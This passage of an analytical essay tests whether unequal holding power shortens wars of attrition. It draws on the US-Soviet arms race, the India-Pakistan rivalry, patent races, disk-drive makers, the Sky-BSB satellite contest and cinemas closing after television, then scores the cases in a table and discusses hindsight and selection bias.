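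American analysts also struggled to measure the Soviet burden. In 1976, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. The agency raised its estimate because the existing army had cost more than analysts thought, not because they had found a larger one. If the United States was still so unsure of its rival's burden after 30 years, Kydd's model gives some reason to expect a long race.

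Nuclear weapons reduced the value of being richer. Even in the Cuban missile crisis, American superiority did not make a nuclear war tolerable for the United States. Once each side could destroy the other after absorbing an attack, building more missiles gave either side little advantage.

Agreements to limit weapons may have prolonged the US-Soviet arms race. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) contrasts the two countries' extensive, long-standing restraint with a nineteenth-century naval race in which Britain and France attempted no arms diplomacy. Limits make a race cheaper, so rivals can keep it up for longer. In the random equilibrium of the classic war of attrition, halving both sides' yearly costs doubles the expected duration.

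The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks the race ended because the Soviet Union fell further behind. In *Why has the India-Pakistan Rivalry Been so Enduring* (2006), he argues that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev used his country's economic stagnation to begin radical reforms, and would have faced much less pressure to reform if the Soviet Union had stayed as strong as the West. If Paul is right, a widening gap helped to end the race, as the prediction suggests. But a large gap had already existed for decades without ending it. Gorbachev's own convictions and the independence movements inside the Soviet Union also contributed to the collapse, and their effects can't be separated from that of the widening gap.

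### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have been rivals since the partition of British India in 1947. They had fought four wars by the time Paul wrote, and they fought again for four days in May 2025. India is far larger, so the prediction seems to imply that Pakistan should have given up long ago. Paul argues that India's advantage is "truncated", meaning that India is much stronger overall but the two sides are close to equal in Kashmir, which both claim.

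The table shows that how unequal the rivals appear depends heavily on the measure. The ratios come from Paul's figures for 2002 to 2004. The last column applies the parity formula that Slantchev used for armies, in which equal sides score 1 and very unequal sides score close to 0.

| Measure | India to Pakistan | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output at market exchange rates | 8.5 to 1 | 0.21 |
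| Population | 6.7 to 1 | 0.26 |
| Defence spending | 5.8 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Active soldiers | 2.1 to 1 | 0.64 |
| Conventional strength, as an Indian parliamentary committee judged it | 1.2 to 1 | 0.91 |

Geography explains part of the difference. About half of India's land forces are on the Chinese border or elsewhere in the country, while Pakistan can concentrate most of its forces against India. Pakistan can move its troops into position in about four days, compared with seven to ten for India. Kashmir's mountains also make it easy for small groups to cross the front line undetected. Some Indian commanders think securing parts of it would take a superiority of at least 30 to 1.

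India's larger economy would matter most in a long war, but Pakistan has been able to avoid one. Paul notes that diplomatic pressure from the great powers has cut wars short and that, since the late 1980s, Pakistan's nuclear weapons have deterred a large Indian offensive. Help from China and the United States also narrowed the gap between the two countries. When India won decisively in 1971, Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, but could then concentrate its forces in the west.

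In 2001 and 2002, India tried to use its greater resources without fighting. After an attack on its parliament, it mobilised its army for months, partly in the hope that Pakistan would suffer more from having to match it. Paul calls the results less than satisfactory.

Neither India nor Pakistan has yielded in their rivalry or found its cost unbearable. Paul puts defence spending at under 3 per cent of national income in India and nearly 5 per cent in Pakistan, where it takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, though foreign aid has paid for some of it. He adds that powerful groups in both countries benefit from the rivalry and so have a reason to obstruct peace.

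Many scholars instead attribute the rivalry between India and Pakistan to the dispute over Kashmir or to incompatible national identities. Paul accepts that both matter but doubts that either is enough to explain it. China has settled territorial disputes with Russia and Vietnam, and Hindus and Muslims have lived together in most of India for centuries. Many of the Pakistani leaders who used religion to rally support against India were not particularly religious themselves.

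Paul's argument saves the prediction a little too easily, because in almost any long rivalry between unequal states, a researcher could find some local measure on which they were close to equal. A fair test would be to measure the local balance in many rivalries first, and then see which of them lasted. Paul presents his study as a preliminary probe of one case and calls for others.

The broader evidence Paul cites is mixed. In one study of 173 rivalries, the great majority ended when a side suffered a decisive defeat, became exhausted or accepted that it was inferior. But another study classed 80 per cent of 229 conflicts between 1816 and 2001 as asymmetric, so unequal states often have rivalries. Since Paul wrote, India's economy has grown to roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's, and the rivalry has continued. This counts against a prediction based on total resources but fits Paul's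 view that Pakistan's nuclear weapons would still hold India back.

### Why a small lead can end a patent race

A small lead can be decisive when firms race to invent something, because the race ends when one of them succeeds. Suppose two firms are competing for a patent worth 100. The research takes ten months and costs each firm 6 a month, or 60 in all. If the firms start level, each has an even chance of winning the patent. That chance is worth 50, which is less than the research costs, so each firm would like the other to drop out.

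If A has a one-month lead, it needs to spend another 54 to win 100, so it will continue whatever B does. B can see that it would spend nine months on research and finish second, so it quits at once. Unlike a war of attrition, this race has no second equilibrium in which the leader gives way.

Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that any lead, however small, can have this effect. In a 1985 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader then finishes at the pace it would have chosen without a rival. Both results depend on the leader being able to respond before the laggard can overtake it. If B could secretly do three months' work in one, it might be ahead before A noticed. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the laggard may stay in the race when it has a chance to leapfrog the leader like this.

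Luck can also give the laggard a reason to stay. Suppose the patent requires two breakthroughs, and each firm has a 10 per cent chance per month of making its next one. A has made one and B has made none. B wins only if it makes two before A makes its second, which happens one time in four, so its expected prize is 25. The race lasts seven and a half months on average. If research costs 6 a month, B expects to spend 45 and should quit. If it costs 2 a month, B expects to spend 15 and should stay, even though it will probably lose.

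A wider gap can still end this cheaper race. If B needed three breakthroughs and A needed one, B's chance of winning would fall to one in eight, and it should quit even at a cost of 2 a month. These models therefore support the prediction when catching up is slow or expensive, but a small lead has much less effect when catching up is quick and cheap.

### Laggards in the disk-drive industry

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, looked for this kind of behaviour among makers of computer disk drives, who competed to store more data in less space. He found that firms behind the leader innovated more, the opposite of what would be expected if a lead discouraged rivals. He controlled for financing constraints, technological opportunity and the turnover of firms.

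The pattern matches earlier theoretical work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader gains less from a new product because it would replace the leader's own sales. Suppose the leader earns 40 a year from its current drive, a laggard earns 10, and a better drive would bring either of them 60. Inventing it would add 20 a year to the leader's earnings and 50 to the laggard's. The laggard has more at stake, so it may have more holding power even though it is behind.

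Leads may last longer once a technology matures. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* describes a racing model with several generations of product and tests it on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small firms bring their own inventions to market when they pioneer a new generation or improve a young one, but license them to others in mature generations, where the leaders tend to stay ahead. A lagging firm may therefore have its best chance of overtaking the leader when a new generation begins.

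Lerner's result counts against the idea that falling behind generally discourages firms from innovating. It does not show how long races lasted, because a firm can innovate a great deal one year and leave the industry the next.

### Sky and British Satellite Broadcasting

Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting to British homes by satellite on 5 February 1989. Its officially licensed rival, British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), did not start satellite service until 29 April 1990. Few households would buy two incompatible dishes, so each company had a strong interest in outlasting the other. They merged on 2 November 1990, 21 months after Sky's launch but only six months after BSB's.

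Sky had a large head start. According to *British Sky Broadcasting Group Plc*, a company history, it had already placed 750,000 dishes when BSB launched. The website Tekkiepix reports that by late 1990 Sky had sold a million dishes and was losing £2 million a week, while BSB had sold fewer than 100,000 and was losing four times as much. Tekkiepix gives no source for these figures, but the one for Sky's losses is plausible, since Terra Media's *British Satellite Broadcasting* puts them at £95 million over ten months, or about £2.2 million a week. *Simonds-Gooding's Brief Orbit* (Kruger 1991) reports that BSB's losses had passed £1 billion by the time of the merger.

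The merger looked much more like a surrender by BSB than a draw. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Company in U.K. Faces Hurdles* (1991) reported that the new company kept all four of Sky's channels but only one of BSB's, and planned to use only Sky's satellite after two years. So the side with the lower weekly cost won, whereas it would usually have lost in the random equilibrium of the classic model.

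Sky was stronger in only some ways. Its parent company, News Corporation, was so deep in debt that it nearly defaulted that winter, while BSB had several large companies behind it. According to Terra Media, Murdoch told Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher four days before the merger that Sky and BSB would have to combine because both were losing money. BSB may have had larger reserves but been less willing to use them.

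Besides its losses, BSB was late, partly because a consortium takes longer to decide things than a company run by one man, as the economist John Kay points out. The government had also made BSB use a new transmission standard, which Sky avoided by broadcasting from a Luxembourg satellite. Holden (1998), in *The History of the Development of British Satellite Broadcasting Policy, 1977-1992*, blames conflicts within government for a policy that Sky could defeat by operating outside existing legislation. With a better product at the right time, BSB might have won despite its higher costs.

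The management scholar Rita McGrath compares this contest to the one between XM and Sirius, two American satellite radio companies that also fought a war of attrition and ended it by merging. XM and Sirius were much more evenly matched, with about 7.6 million and 6 million subscribers at the end of 2006. They launched in 2001 and 2002 and did not agree to merge until February 2007, so they fought for about five years. This fits the prediction that more equal rivals fight longer, though the two markets differed in many other ways.

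### Cinemas that closed late

Takahashi (2015), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied a much larger set of contests. Cinema audiences shrank as the share of American households with a television rose from less than one in ten in 1950 to almost nine in ten by 1960. Nearly all cinemas had a single screen, so an owner losing customers could either bear the losses or close, and each owner stood to gain if a local rival closed first. Takahashi estimates that this incentive to outlast rivals delayed closures by 2.7 years on average.

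Little of this delay came from cinemas trying to outlast one another. The 2.7 years is the difference between the estimated closing dates and those under a plan that would maximise the combined profits of all the cinemas in a county. Under that plan, a cinema might have to close while still making money, because its rivals would gain more than it lost. Takahashi (2013), in a working-paper version of *Estimating a War of Attrition* covering 2,606 counties, attributes about 96 per cent of the delay to owners having no reason to make that sacrifice. That part of the delay would have occurred even if the owners had all known one another's costs.

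The remaining 4 per cent, about five weeks, is time owners spent losing money because they hoped a rival with unknown costs would give up first. In counties with two cinemas, this wait averaged eight weeks. (Both averages leave out counties with no such delay by 1955.) The waits were short because audiences kept falling, which made waiting more expensive and left less for the winner to gain. When Takahashi recalculated the contests with television ownership fixed at its initial level, the average wait in counties with two cinemas rose to 1.8 years.

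These estimates show what waiting costs when rivals can't see each other's position, but not whether inequality shortens the wait. In Takahashi's model, each cinema owner would gain some amount by closing, which rivals can't see, and the one who would gain most closes first. The date of the first closure depends only on how weak that cinema is, much as in Oprea and colleagues' experiment. If two pairs of cinemas had the same combined holding power, the first closure would therefore come sooner in the more unequal pair. But this follows from how the model works, and Takahashi does not test it separately.

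Takahashi also mentions a more recent contest between the American bookshop chains Borders and Barnes & Noble. Borders lost money from 2006 until its bankruptcy in 2011, yet between 2005 and 2009 it only reduced its number of large stores from 528 to 511. Almost 70 per cent of the two chains' stores overlapped, so each could expect to gain many of the other's customers by outlasting it.

### Scoring the cases

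The table sorts the main cases by whether unequal holding power seems to have shortened the contest.

| Contest | Inequality | Length | Result for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky and BSB | Weekly losses of about 1 to 4 | 6 to 21 months | Fits |
| Britain and Germany | Naval spending of about 2 to 1 | About 6 years | Fits weakly |
| United States, Britain and Japan | Output of about 6 to 2 to 1 | About 3 years | Fits weakly |
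| United States and Soviet Union | Output of 2 or 3 to 1 | About 40 years | Contradicts |
| India and Pakistan | 8.5 to 1 in output, 1.2 to 1 in conventional strength | Since 1947 | Contradicts by output, fits by conventional strength |
| Disk drives | Leader against laggards | Not measured | Cannot be scored, but counts against discouragement |
| Cinemas | Not measured | Weeks of waiting at a loss | Cannot be scored |

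Simply counting these results would be a poor test of the prediction, because it compares pairs with the same combined holding power and no two of these pairs have that. Six years may be short for a race between great powers but long for one between television companies. The United States and the Soviet Union also had far more combined power than any other pair in the table, which could explain why their race was long even if inequality shortened it.

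Hindsight makes the fits look better than they are. A careful observer might have expected Germany, with its growing economy, to outlast Britain before 1909, or backed BSB's wealthy shareholders against an indebted News Corporation in 1990. Once the result is known, it is easy to choose the measure that favours the winner, and the table's results for these two contests depend on such a choice.

The selection effect also applies to lists of famous races. Canada does not try to match the American armed forces, so there is no race between them to list. Such lists may also favour long and dramatic contests over those that ended quietly after a year or two.

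Takahashi's data on cinemas suggest a way around some of these problems. They include 520 counties with exactly two cinemas in 1949, whether or not either later closed. The yearbooks he used also list the number of seats in many cinemas, so a researcher could compare evenly matched pairs with unequal pairs that had the same total number of seats. However, seat numbers are often missing, and in a shrinking market the larger cinema may have to close first.
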